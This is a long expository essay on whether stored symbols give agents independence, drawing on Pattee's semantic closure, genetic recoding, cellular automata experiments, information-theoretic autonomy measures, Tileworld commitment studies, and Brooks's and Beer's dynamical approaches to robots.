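Inert tokens also make self-reproduction easier. A machine might copy itself by inspecting its own parts, but Rocha points out that an enzyme would have to unfold to expose its interior. Von Neumann instead designed a self-reproducing machine that carries a description of itself on a tape. The description cannot include the tape, because it would then have to include a description of the description, and so on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, explains that he avoided this regress by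 using the tape twice. A building unit reads it as instructions for a new machine, and a copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells also use DNA in these two ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it when they divide.

A cell has to read its DNA to make the enzymes that read DNA. Pattee calls this circle semantic closure. He concludes that a gene or a protein has a function only as part of a self-reproducing cell.

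### How inert is DNA?

Biologists have since tested whether the genetic code is arbitrary in the way this account requires. Several codons can specify the same amino acid, and these are called synonymous. Serine, for example, has six. *Engineering Pyrrolysine Systems for Genetic Code Expansion and Reprogramming* describes a version of the bacterium *E. coli* in which researchers replaced two serine codons, and one of the codons that mark the end of a protein, with synonyms throughout the genome. This took more than 18,000 changes. They then deleted the molecules that normally read the three codons and supplied new ones that made these codons add amino acids from outside the normal code. The codon TCG had a different effect once the molecules that read it changed, as one would expect of a symbol.

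Synonymous codons are not fully interchangeable, though. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* reports that replacing them is often lethal. Some replacements create new places where the cell starts copying DNA into RNA, which disturbs the activity of other genes. The researchers built an *E. coli* genome that uses only 57 codons, but they first had to work out the rules behind the lethal effects of 62,007 replacements.

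The speed at which a ribosome reads codons can also affect the protein it builds. Cells contain fewer transfer RNAs for some codons than for others, and *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* explains that the ribosome takes longer on average to read the codons with fewer. A protein can begin to fold while the ribosome is still building it, so a delay may change its final shape. *Translational Control by Ribosome Pausing in Bacteria* describes a study of gamma-B crystallin, a protein in the lens of the eye. Synonymous codon replacements kept its amino acids the same but changed the speed of translation, and with it the protein's stability, solubility and shape. The mapping from codons to amino acids is therefore rate-independent, but the finished protein can still depend on the speed of translation.

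Nobody yet knows how often this matters to an organism. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, experiments in human cells found that synonymous changes rarely affect fitness, while experiments in yeast found that many do, although other researchers have questioned the yeast methods. In *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026) removed 13 of the 64 codons from several important genes in an alga's chloroplasts, and the algae survived and kept photosynthesising. DNA is clearly a good memory, but its sequence also has physical effects that do not depend on which amino acids it encodes.

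### The illusion of isolated symbols

Pattee warned readers not to conclude that symbols are free of physics. He thought computers encourage this mistake because their users can follow a program without considering the hardware. But a computer needs power, a way to get rid of heat, and a great many switches to connect its memory to its physical operation. He wrote that distinguishing things clearly is not the same as isolating them from each other, and biologists distinguish genes from bodies without supposing that either is independent of the other.

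His mathematics supports the warning. Nobody can solve the equations of a non-integrable constraint separately from those of the system it controls. The motion of the loom's hook, for example, depends on both the card and the drive. Non-integrability lets a memory control a system, but it also couples the two whenever the system reads the memory.

Only the token at rest is decoupled from the dynamics around it, which greatly limits any claim that stored symbols make an agent independent. Once Shakey acts on its stored statement about a door, the real door affects what happens. Cariani describes the autonomy of organisms as partial and provisional, because they constantly exchange matter and information with their surroundings. Pattee's physics helps to explain how an agent can act on information about something absent, but it does not make the agent independent of its history.

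His argument was also more about heredity than behaviour. He thought that an insect landing on a twig in a gusty wind must rely on continuous real-time dynamics, because symbols would be too slow. Even if brains contained no static symbols, he wrote, biologists would still need them to describe genes. Rocha wanted symbols for exploring alternative actions, so he needed some reason to think that behaviour works like heredity.

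### Three criteria for a material representation

Rocha and Wim Hordijk, who was then at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to connect the two by basing a general definition of representation on genetics. They proposed three criteria:

- **Decoupled memory.** The tokens are inert within the system that uses them, and the system can copy, combine and change them without decoding them.
- **Construction code.** Machinery in the system uses the tokens to assemble building blocks, according to a mapping that could have been different.
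- **Self-organisation with selection.** The building blocks form active structures under physical laws, and selection favours the tokens that lead to successful ones.

The requirement for self-organisation matches the conclusion of *Evolution with Material Symbol Systems* (Rocha, 2001) that symbols are necessary for open-ended evolution, but only if organisms' bodies form through material self-organisation.

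This definition differs from that of the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that a representation stands in for something absent. Rocha and Hordijk object that a gene never takes the place of its protein in the cell's chemistry. The cell uses the gene to make the protein. They add that a representation need not correspond to anything outside the system, just as a single gene may not correspond to any single trait.

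These criteria suit genes better than the machines in this debate. Shakey's statement about the door is inert, and a program can copy it without interpreting it. But the statement stands in for the door while the planner searches for a route. Programmers also designed the notation, without any self-organisation of building blocks. Shakey's map would therefore probably fail the criteria, although it is a clear example of the stable memory that strong agency is supposed to require. Rocha and Hordijk offered the criteria as guidelines for thinking about cognition, and considered the search for anything in the brain that meets them beyond their expertise.

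### An attempt to evolve a memory

Pattee left the origin of symbols largely unexplained. *Life and Reference* objects that he appeals to natural selection without showing how physical constraints became symbolic controls. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who build on his work, agree in *Closing the Loop* (2024) that there is still no general model of how semantic closure arose. Rocha and Hordijk approached this problem with the cellular automata that Rocha had already used to study codes.

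Each cell in these automata responds to a neighbourhood of seven cells, including itself, which has 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements of on and off. A rule is a table that sets the cell's next state, on or off, for each arrangement, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible rules. Every cell uses the same table, all cells update together, and the row's two ends join to form a ring.

Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield evolved a rule for the majority task, in which every cell in a row must end up in the state that was more common at the start. Under this rule, solid blocks of on cells and off cells form first. Where an off block lies to the left of an on block, a checkerboard of alternating cells appears between them and spreads into both at one cell per step. Where an on block lies to the left of an off block, the border stays still. The checkerboard therefore tends to use up the narrower block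 first, and the surviving block then spreads back across the checkerboard at three cells per step.

Researchers call the regular regions domains and the borders between them particles. In random rows of 149 cells, this rule is right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a rule that only expands large blocks. In rows of 999 cells, the figures are 71 and 50 per cent.

Rocha's second task, the AND task, tests whether both halves of the row started mostly on. Rocha and Hordijk expected it to favour rules that could hold one region's result until information arrived from elsewhere. They used a genetic algorithm to search for such rules. It started with 100 candidates, of which 20 encoded some of the best rules for the majority task and 80 were random.

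The algorithm scored each rule on 100 starting rows. Fifty tested the majority task, with the proportion of on cells spread evenly between none and all. The other fifty tested the AND task, and in 25 of them both halves of the row were mostly on. Fully random rows would have favoured rules that turned everything off.

The best AND rule was the specialised one from Rocha's earlier study, which scored 0.839 in random rows of 149 cells. In addition to solid blocks and the checkerboard, it used a fourth domain, usually a repeating pattern of two on cells and one off. This pattern can spread into a checkerboard, but its borders with solid on and off blocks do not move by themselves. It can therefore act as a static store, holding an intermediate result beside a solid block until a moving border arrives and replaces the pattern with on or off cells.

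The rule did worse in longer rows. In his earlier paper, Rocha reported that it scored 76 per cent on the AND task with 599 cells and 75.4 per cent with 999, barely above the 75 per cent expected from always turning every cell off. The store that the rule creates gave it little measurable advantage at those lengths.

### Why the store was not a symbol

Rocha and Hordijk thought that the automata met two of their criteria, because the cells organised themselves and the genetic algorithm selected among rules. They also accepted the collisions between particles as a construction code, because these turned information from the starting row into a final state, and evolution could change how they did so. But they concluded that the particles were not decoupled memory.

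Rocha and Hordijk gave timing as one reason. The cellular automaton's result depends on when particles meet, so rearranging the on cells can change the answer even if their number stays the same. They compared this to arithmetic in which 2 + 2 equals 4 only if the numbers meet at the right time. A computer, by contrast, gives the same answer however fast it runs.

Reading the store also destroys it, because the arriving border reacts with the stored pattern. DNA survives being read because separate machinery reads it. The automaton has no such machinery, so it cannot copy or rearrange the stored pattern without triggering its effects.

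A memory can lose its contents when read and still qualify as a memory. Reading a value from an ordinary computer memory chip drains the stored charge, and the chip then writes the value back. The more serious defect is the lack of a separate reader, because the separation between a memory and its reader is central to Pattee's account. The experiment did come close to producing stability. The stored pattern keeps its value until something reaches it, which is much of what Rocha had earlier asked of a stable memory, although the row cannot read it on demand.

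Cellular automata can contain symbols. Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine for a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. Pesavento describes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* how the machine reads a tape, builds an inactive pattern of cells from the description, and then activates it. Rocha and Hordijk suspected that their own automata were too simple, partly because every cell followed the same rule. Von Neumann's cells also all follow the same rule, so that cannot be the whole explanation. But he designed the tape and the reader, whereas Rocha and Hordijk wanted those roles to emerge without anyone assigning them.

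The tests may also have done little to favor the evolution of a separate reader. Each row had to reach one answer once, so a rule gained no direct benefit from copying a stored result or using it twice. A task that rewarded reuse might have produced a different outcome.

Even a successful experiment would have shown more about how symbols arise than about agency, because a row of cells does not compare possible actions. In rows of 149 cells, the AND rule combined information from distant regions fairly well without any memory that Rocha and Hordijk would accept as symbolic.

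## How much independence does stored memory give, and can it be measured?

The main formal objection to Rocha's two classes of agent follows from Ashby's view of memory. If an agent's memory is part of its state, agents in both classes are state-determined.

The objection takes only three equations. Let x stand for the parts of a robot that change as it works, such as its position and speed. Let m stand for the contents of its memory, and e for the state of its environment. At each step:

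next x = f(x, m, e)

next m = w(x, m, e)

next e = g(x, e)

The function w usually returns m unchanged and changes it only when the robot writes to its memory. If we count x and m together as the robot's state, s, then the present s and e determine the next s and e. The robot and its environment therefore form one state-determined system, as the thermostat and its room do.

Suppose the robot has four possible movement states and ten bits of memory. Ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so the robot has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 states in total. An engineer could replace its program with a table that lists the next state for each combination of current state and sensor reading. The robot would behave exactly as before, although nothing in the table is labeled "memory".

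The same construction works for any deterministic machine with a finite memory, but it does not show that m behaves like x. In most rows of the robot's table, the movement state changes while the ten stored bits stay the same, and anyone could discover this by studying the table. Rocha's distinction can still hold despite the objection if that pattern matters for some other reason.

### Decoupled from what, and for how long?

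Rocha and Hordijk consider a version of this objection. They argue that a system needs a store of alternative starting conditions to evolve. They accept that this store could just be a second dynamical system that works on a different time scale and sets the starting conditions of the first. But they argue that for the whole arrangement to evolve, a third system must store the starting conditions of the second, and so on without end. They take this regress from von Neumann and conclude that it is better to treat the store as a memory.

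The regress continues only if every store needs another store to supply its alternatives. DNA does not need one, because mutation and natural selection supply them. A slow system that changes by accident can therefore end the regress, and calling it a memory is partly a choice about how to describe it. Rocha and Hordijk seem to accept this, since they say differences in time scale help decide what counts as a memory.

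Their fuller reply builds on Rocha's earlier concession that a memory is stable only relative to a time scale. They add that it is a memory only while some machinery can read it, much as a written text is useful only while somebody knows the script.

How independent the switch of a two-threshold thermostat appears depends on the time scale. With the numbers used earlier for the room, and thresholds of 19 and 21 degrees, the heater stays on for about an hour at a time and off for about 20 minutes. Over ten minutes, the switch usually stays in one position while the air temperature changes, but over a day the air moves the switch dozens of times, and the two are plainly coupled. The night setting of a digital thermostat may stay the same all winter. Genes last far longer, and Rocha and Hordijk point out that living organisms still carry many of the genes that primordial organisms used. This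 series has no obvious point at which a coupled component becomes decoupled.

The way a component holds its value might provide a sharper distinction, but it would not support Rocha's argument, because the switch holds its position exactly without having a code or being a symbol. A thick brick wall in the same room might lose half of its difference from the air temperature every ten hours. It would retain 93 per cent of the difference after one hour and less than 4 per cent after two days. The wall's record of past warmth fades, while the switch keeps its position until the air crosses a threshold.

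The need for a reader is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because changing the reader can completely change a symbol's effect, as happened with the recoded *E. coli*. The wall warms the air directly, so it has no reader to change. But having a reader does not make a memory independent of anything, since each reading couples the memory to its reader again.

So Rocha's distinction still holds, as a difference of degree in how long a memory stays unaffected and a difference in kind in how it acts. Neither difference makes the whole agent independent of its history.

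### Three devices and a coin

How much independence can one stored bit supply? Information theory gives an exact answer in simple cases. It measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. If a variable X takes various values with probabilities p, then

H(X) = −Σ p × log₂ p

where Σ means that one adds up the terms for all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(A|E) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, when an observer knows E.

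Suppose that an environment shows a fair coin, E, at each step, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. Each of three devices answers with an output, A, which is also 0 or 1:

- The copier outputs E.
- The keeper stores the first coin as M. After that, it outputs E if M is 0 and the opposite of E if M is 1. Logicians write this as E XOR M.
- The noise source ignores the coin and outputs a new random bit every time.

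Suppose that, at some step after the first, the observer sees that the present coin is 0. The copier is certain to output 0. The keeper will output 0 if M is 0 and 1 if M is 1. These outputs are equally likely because the first coin was fair, and they are also equally likely when the present coin is 1. The noise source is equally likely to output 0 or 1 whatever the present coin is. H(A|E) is therefore 0 bits for the copier, 1 bit for the keeper and 1 bit for the noise source.

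By this measure, a single stored bit makes the keeper as independent of the present coin as pure noise is. But an observer who also knows M can predict the keeper's output with certainty. Because M is a copy of the first coin, an observer who knows that coin can make the same prediction without inspecting the keeper, while even someone who has seen every coin cannot predict the noise source.

| What the observer knows | Copier | Keeper | Noise source |
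|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The present coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The present coin and the first coin | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Every coin since the start | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The keeper's memory makes its action independent of the present, but the action still depends on the past. Even the score of 1 bit overstates the keeper's independence. An observer who sees one coin and the keeper's answer can work out M from whether the two match, and can then predict every later answer. Over 1,000 steps, the coins from those steps leave only one bit of the keeper's whole output undetermined, compared with 1,000 bits for the noise source. More generally, a deterministic device that starts with k bits of memory can never produce more than k bits of output that its later inputs don't determine, however long it runs.

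The score also depends on what the observer counts. A single keeper either copies every coin or reverses every coin, so an observer who watched one keeper for a year and calculated H(A|E) from that record would get 0 bits. The observer would get 1 bit only by pooling many keepers that started with different coins.

The noise source is the most independent of the three devices, but it doesn't choose anything. A device can also choose, in Rocha's sense of exploring alternatives, without being more independent than the keeper. Suppose a fourth device stores a goal and two possible rules, "repeat the coin" and "reverse the coin". Its goal is to match each later coin if the first coin was 0, and to differ from each later coin if the first was 1. At every step it computes what each rule would produce, compares both results with its goal, and follows the rule that meets it.

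This device gives the same answers as the keeper on every possible run, so no statistic calculated from coins and outputs can distinguish them, even though one compares stored alternatives and the other flips a bit. An observer has to look inside a device to learn whether it explores alternatives.

### Giving no credit for noise

H(A|E) has the obvious fault of rewarding randomness. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that avoids this. They called their proposal tentative, and remarked that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare for such a basic concept. Their measure is the information that a system's present state gives about its next state, beyond what the environment already gives. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*,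 write it as

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Here Sₙ is the state of the system at step n, Eₙ is the state of the environment, and m is the number of earlier environmental states that the analyst takes into account. The letter I stands for mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Everything after the vertical bar is what the analyst already knows. In terms of entropy, the formula is

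Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The first term measures how uncertain the system's next state is when the analyst knows only the environment. The second measures the uncertainty due to noise, which remains even when the analyst also knows the system's present state. A system therefore scores well only if knowing its environment leaves its next state uncertain and also knowing its present state removes that uncertainty.

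To apply the formula to the coin, let each device's output in response to the coin at step n be part of its state at step n + 1. The copier's next state is the current coin, so both terms are 0 and it scores 0 bits. For the noise source, neither the coin nor the device's last output helps predict its next output, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The keeper's state consists of M and its latest output. An analyst who knows only the recent coins has one bit of uncertainty about the keeper's next state, because M is unknown, and none after also learning its current state. The keeper therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

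These scores of 0, 1 and 0 fit the idea that a device with a memory has something a reflex and a random generator both lack. But the keeper scores 1 only while the analyst's window leaves out the first coin. If m is large enough to include it, the analyst already knows M, so the first term and the keeper's score both fall to 0.

The score also depends on which variables the analyst counts as the system. Suppose the analyst records the keeper's output but not M. If m is 0, the score is 0 bits, because the last output mixed M with an earlier coin that the analyst has not included. If m is 1, the analyst knows that coin and can recover M from the last output, so the score is 1 bit. Ashby's pendulum likewise became predictable only when the experimenter recorded the right variables.

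Bertschinger and colleagues intended Aₘ for systems that cannot influence their environment, which is true of the three devices. For a system with full control over its environment, they recommended leaving the environment out:

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

If a system's own actions produce the state of the environment, an analyst who subtracts what can be predicted from the environment also subtracts the system's contribution. The keeper has an A* of 1 bit because M can always be predicted from the keeper's state one step earlier.

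Researchers call the difference A* − Aₘ non-trivial informational closure. A positive value is supposed to indicate how far a system models its environment. For the keeper, the difference is 0 when the window leaves out the first coin and 1 bit when the window includes it. The keeper stores the same bit in both cases, but the longer window makes that bit count as modelling the environment instead of as autonomy.

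### Where the history begins

Suppose the manufacturer tosses a coin to set M before the keeper leaves the factory. The new device behaves like the old one, but M can't be determined from any record of the coins it has seen, so it scores 1 bit however long the window is. Its score drops to 0 only if we count the factory as part of its environment.

A memory can therefore be fully independent of an agent's own history if something put it there before that history began. An animal's DNA, for example, does not come from anything the animal has encountered, although its ancestors' environments helped to select it. This is awkward for anyone who connects independence with choice, because the factory setting is the only thing about the device that its own experience could not have affected, and therefore the only thing it had no chance to choose.

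It also makes Aₘ hard to interpret as the window grows. In a deterministic agent that started with no unexplained contents, everything in memory eventually traces to some input. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, notes that with a large enough m the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. The formula subtracts fresh noise, as the noise source shows, but a random bit that a system generates once and then stores would raise its Aₘ for as long as the system kept it.

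### Which side is doing the remembering?

The formulas use observed correlations, which can be ambiguous when a system and its environment affect each other. For example, a box holds one bit, and a lamp next to it is on when the bit is 1. Either the box keeps its bit and the lamp copies it, or the lamp keeps its state and the box copies the lamp. Someone who only watches will see the same thing in both cases, since the box and lamp always agree and neither ever changes.

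Aₘ is 0 in both versions because the lamp already shows what is in the box. A*, calculated over many boxes with different bits, is 1 bit in both versions, even where only the lamp stores the bit. To tell the versions apart, one can switch the lamp by hand and see whether the box changes with it.

Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal version of their measure for cases where the analyst knows how the parts affect each other. Like Ashby's test for independence, it relies on the effects of setting variables rather than on observed correlations.

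Intervention does not settle every case. Bertschinger and colleagues warn that when system and environment act synergetically, nobody can attribute the result to either alone. The keeper's output is an example, because M and the coin together determine whether the next output will be 0 or 1, but neither alone helps predict it.

Ingel and colleagues try to deal with this by dividing the information about the agent's next state into four parts: what comes only from the agent's present state, what comes only from the environment, what is available from either, and what requires both. They show that A₀, the version of the measure that uses only the environment's present state, is the sum of the agent-only part and the part that requires both. They suspect that the agent-only part may be a better measure of autonomy, but leave the question open.

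The keeper's score depends heavily on what the analyst wants to predict. Predicting only its next output requires both M and the coin, so the agent-only measure is 0. The keeper's whole next state also includes M, which the coin does not reveal, so for that target the measure is above 0. Both results are mathematically correct. They differ because the formula does not specify whether keeping a bit and using it should count as one achievement or two.

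### Scores for evolved and trained agents

Albantakis compared many of these measures on simulated agents that had to follow a path on a grid. Each agent had a small control network of sensors, motors and at most four hidden units, which did not connect directly to the outside world. All the units were simple on-off gates, and simulated evolution determined their functions and connections.

Symbols along the path indicated which way the agent should turn. In one version of the task, 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right. In another, the meanings were assigned at random for each trial, so the agent had to learn and remember them. This second version is close to the keeper's situation, since the correct turn depends on the present symbol and on one bit from earlier in the trial. A third version used four symbols, again with random meanings.

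Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents in the fixed-meaning version completed every path, compared with 31 in the two-symbol random version and 16 in the four-symbol version. She analysed the 97 agents that completed every path, using the last four sensor readings in place of the environment's state.

Aₘ was close to 0 bits when the meanings were fixed and about 1 bit in both random versions. Albantakis thinks that, at least in the two-symbol version, this bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, and that it might disappear if the analysis included more of the past. That is what happens to the keeper. None of the successful agents in the four-symbol version used both of the sensors that carried the symbols, which may explain why the extra symbols didn't require a larger memory. Two of these agents used neither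 sensor and must have found their way by some other strategy.

The sensors gave the least information about the motors in the two-symbol random version, which also fits the coin example. An agent that consults its memory responds less predictably to what it senses now.

However, Aₘ hardly varied among agents that had evolved for the same task, although their networks differed considerably. It seems to be more a measure of how much memory the task demands than of how an agent is built. A causal version of the measure, which Albantakis calculated by setting the sensors to all their possible states, did vary among agents with the same task. The correlation between the two versions was 0.70. She also calculated how much the hidden units contributed to the direct causes of each agent's movements, and this contribution did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

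Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave identically and differ widely in autonomy. If she is right, an experimenter cannot establish autonomy by watching behaviour, and has to know the mechanism. She also thinks memory should not be discounted altogether, because it gives a system autonomy from its immediate surroundings. This benefit is more modest than the one Rocha wanted, and it does not depend on symbols. The successful agents all had at least one hidden unit that fed back into itself, and such a unit can hold a bit without any separate machinery to read it.

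Ingel and colleagues calculated the measures for agents that learned by trial and error during a single training process. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. Before each repetition, the environment hid the whole pattern with probability h, so the agent sometimes had to work from memory. Its memory was a part of its neural network that carried information from one step to the next. The researchers trained 30 agents for each of 11 values of h from 0 to 1.

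When h was at most 0.5, A₀ was a small part of the information that the agent and environment together gave about the agent's next state, but it was most of that information when h was higher. As one would expect, the agents that could seldom see the pattern relied more on themselves. But A₀ fell in bits, and its share rose only because the total fell even faster. Whether those agents had more or less autonomy therefore depends on whether one reports A₀ as a share of the total or in bits.

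The researchers then tested whether the measure predicted how well an agent coped with misleading information. They replaced the visible symbols with wrong ones a fifth of the time. An agent that relies on its memory should be able to ignore the wrong symbols. When h was 0.9, where memory mattered most, success correlated modestly with the agent-only part of the information (0.36). When h was 0.1, the correlation was −0.13.

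The result was less expected in another task, where an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and earned a reward for reaching food, which appeared in the corners. Each move carried a small penalty, and the food could vanish before the agent arrived. Ingel and colleagues defined the agent's state as the corner or corners it was heading for. When the chance of the food vanishing was only 4 per cent per step, the best policy was always to go after it. Agents learned to do so, and the agent-only part of the information fell to 0, which by this measure means they had no independence from the food.

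Researchers are still proposing new measures. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), for example, offers information measures of "under-determination" and "self-determination" and illustrates them in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Nobody has yet found a single number that captures what people mean by autonomy, and the coin example suggests why. Anyone defining a measure has to decide how to treat noise, how much history to include and where to draw the system's boundary, and different choices make different devices look independent.

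### Stored plans in a changing world

None of these measures shows when it is useful to be independent of the present. A set of experiments from the early 1990s comes closer, because the experimenters could vary how long an agent relied on what it had stored.

The experiments used Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent delivers tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear while the agent works, at rates the experimenter sets. An agent carrying a tile towards a hole may find that the hole has gone, or that a better one has opened nearby. It can stop to reconsider, but the world keeps changing while it thinks.

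Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with different degrees of commitment. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. The usual summary is that bold agents do better when the world changes slowly and cautious agents do better when it changes fast.

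Martha Pollack, who had helped create Tileworld, then ran a larger experiment in a more complicated version, which she describes in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Her agents also had to watch their fuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and they earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. They could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load used fuel faster. These additions gave the agents more to reason about than the original Tileworld, where every goal was to fill a hole.

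Pollack's agents controlled their thinking by filtering, which means ignoring new options that conflict with a plan they have already adopted. She tested 14 strengths of filtering at 11 rates of change, on a scale from 1 to 60. She ran 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all, and each trial lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock. One tick is the time an agent takes to move one unit of distance.

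More committed agents tended to score higher. The difference between the most and least committed agents was statistically significant at every rate from 3 to 50, but not at 1 or 60. In the slowest world, scores varied widely from trial to trial because an agent could sometimes complete every task it met. In the fastest world, both kinds of agent failed at nearly everything.

As the world changed faster, the benefit of commitment first rose and then fell. Pollack explains this as a trade-off between time spent thinking and opportunities missed. In a slow world, few new options appear and an agent has time to consider them, so it gains little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, and the agent gains more by ignoring new options. But an agent can also complete fewer of its tasks in a fast world, so each missed opportunity matters more.

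Pollack's results therefore confirm that commitment can help, but they do not show the ranking reversing. The benefit shrank in fast worlds but did not become negative at any rate she tested. Her most committed agents may have avoided the worst effects of boldness because filtering still lets an agent consider a new option that conflicts with its plan if the option looks important enough to trigger an override. She also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement, and less did no further harm.

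In Tileworld, an agent's commitment sets the time scale of its memory, and the experimenter sets the time scale of the world. Rocha and Hordijk made decoupling depend on how these two time scales compare, and Pollack's results suggest that its usefulness does too. But the results also separate independence from the environment and the comparing of alternatives, which Rocha's account of strong agency joins together. The most committed agents were the least affected by their surroundings, and they also compared alternatives the least. They did well because comparing takes time, so an agent that could weigh all its options instantly would gain nothing by ignoring them.

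## Can an agent without stored symbols do more than react?

A robot that stores no plans never acts on an outdated one, but it has to sense its surroundings each time it acts. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this was usually worth the effort. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model than to keep a description of it. Rocha would call such robots weak agents at best, because they are coupled to their surroundings. Researchers who study coupled systems deny that this coupling limits the robots to reacting.

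### The world as its own model

Shakey's designers wrote separate programs for seeing, planning and acting. Brooks divided his robots by activity instead. Each activity had its own route from the sensors to the motors and exchanged little with the others. In one robot, the lowest layer kept the machine from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places its sensors could detect. The lowest layer worked without the others, so the builders could test it in a real building before adding more layers.

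Shakey's stored statements about a door could go out of date, but such a robot stores none. When it returns to a door that somebody has shut, its sensors detect a surface and its lowest layer turns it away.

Brooks also thought the programmers of traditional systems did the hardest part of the work themselves. Shakey's programmers decided in advance that its world consisted of rooms, doors and blocks with certain properties, and its rooms contained little else. A robot in an ordinary office has to pick out the relevant features from everything else in the scene. Brooks reported that his robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices, though wandering and exploring are easier than reaching a specified goal in another room.

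Brooks objected only to the objective model that traditional researchers expected, in which each thing in the world has its own entry, stored without regard to how or when the robot learned about it. A history of the paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that people often criticised him for advocating no representation at all.

A robot can use the world in place of a model only for things within reach of its sensors. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018), which is sympathetic to this tradition, describes robots with simple reflex-like loops as confined to the "here-and-now" and unable to learn. Brooks's robots were slightly less limited, because their layers contained small machines with a few internal states and timers. A timer can keep a robot backing away for two seconds after it loses sight of an obstacle, so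 the robot does more than respond to its present input, even though it has no symbol for the obstacle.

### Two coupled systems

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, gave this approach a general mathematical form. Let a stand for the agent's state and e for the state of its environment. Leaving out some fixed quantities, his model is a pair of equations:

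rate of change of a = A(a, S(e))

rate of change of e = E(e, M(a))

The function S picks out the features of the environment that affect the agent, and M picks out the features of the agent that affect the environment. A and E are the laws by which the agent and the environment change, respectively. Neither system's equation can be solved alone, because each contains the other's variable.

The agent's own state, a, also appears in the first equation, so the effect of an input depends on the agent's state when the input arrives. Suppose a simulated fish has one internal variable, which halves at each step and rises by 1 whenever a shadow passes. The fish darts away when the variable reaches 1.5. After a long period without shadows, a single shadow raises the variable from 0 to 1, and the fish stays. If another shadow follows at the next step, the variable becomes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the fish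 darts away. If one step without a shadow comes in between, the variable only reaches 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the fish stays.

The same shadow therefore affects the fish differently after different histories. The fish is coupled and state-determined, and its memory is a fading quantity with no code or separate tokens. A reactive controller could not respond this way, because its equation would contain *S(e)* but not *a*.

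Beer defined an agent's fit with its environment as a constraint on the path that the two systems follow together. For an animal, the constraint might be that its energy never falls to zero. An agent can satisfy such a constraint without containing any description of it. More recently, *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) restated the general view, placing behaviour in the closed loop of controller, body and environment.

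In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, Beer tried the method on a simulated agent. A genetic algorithm had evolved the agent's small neural network to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer first analysed the whole coupled system of agent and environment, then the interaction between them that produced the agent's behaviour, and finally the properties of the individual neurons. An analyst who looked only for a neuron that stood for "circle" would have missed the first two levels of analysis, which include the agent's own movements and their effect on what it sensed.

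### Watt's governor and its computing rival

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the most famous case that control doesn't require representations. In 1995 he compared two ways to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the steam pressure and workload vary. Bechtel describes this comparison in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* and then disputes van Gelder's conclusion.

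A computing governor would repeat a series of steps:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the speed the operator wants.
3. If they match, go back to the start. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, work out how much it should change, and work out how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve, then start again.

A separate part of the machine performs each step and passes its result to the next part. While the later parts calculate, the measured speed stays in a store and is decoupled from the engine, whose real speed may already have changed.

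James Watt's governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Let θ be the angle between each arm and the spindle, Ω the spindle's rate of turning, L the length of an arm, g the strength of gravity, and r the amount of friction. The arms then obey

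acceleration of θ = Ω² × sin θ × cos θ − (g/L) × sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

The three terms represent, in order, the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the drag of the hinge. At a steady speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(LΩ²). For arms half a metre long, θ is about 52 degrees at 0.9 turns per second, 60 degrees at 1 and 66 degrees at 1.1.

The arms take time to reach a new angle. If the spindle jumps from 0.9 to 1.1 turns per second, the arms are at first still at 52 degrees, and the valve is still open as far as before. The governor's response to a given speed therefore depends on where its arms already are, so it has an internal state and is not a purely reactive controller. The arm angle also affects the engine's speed through the valve, which makes the governor and engine a pair of coupled systems of the kind Beer described.

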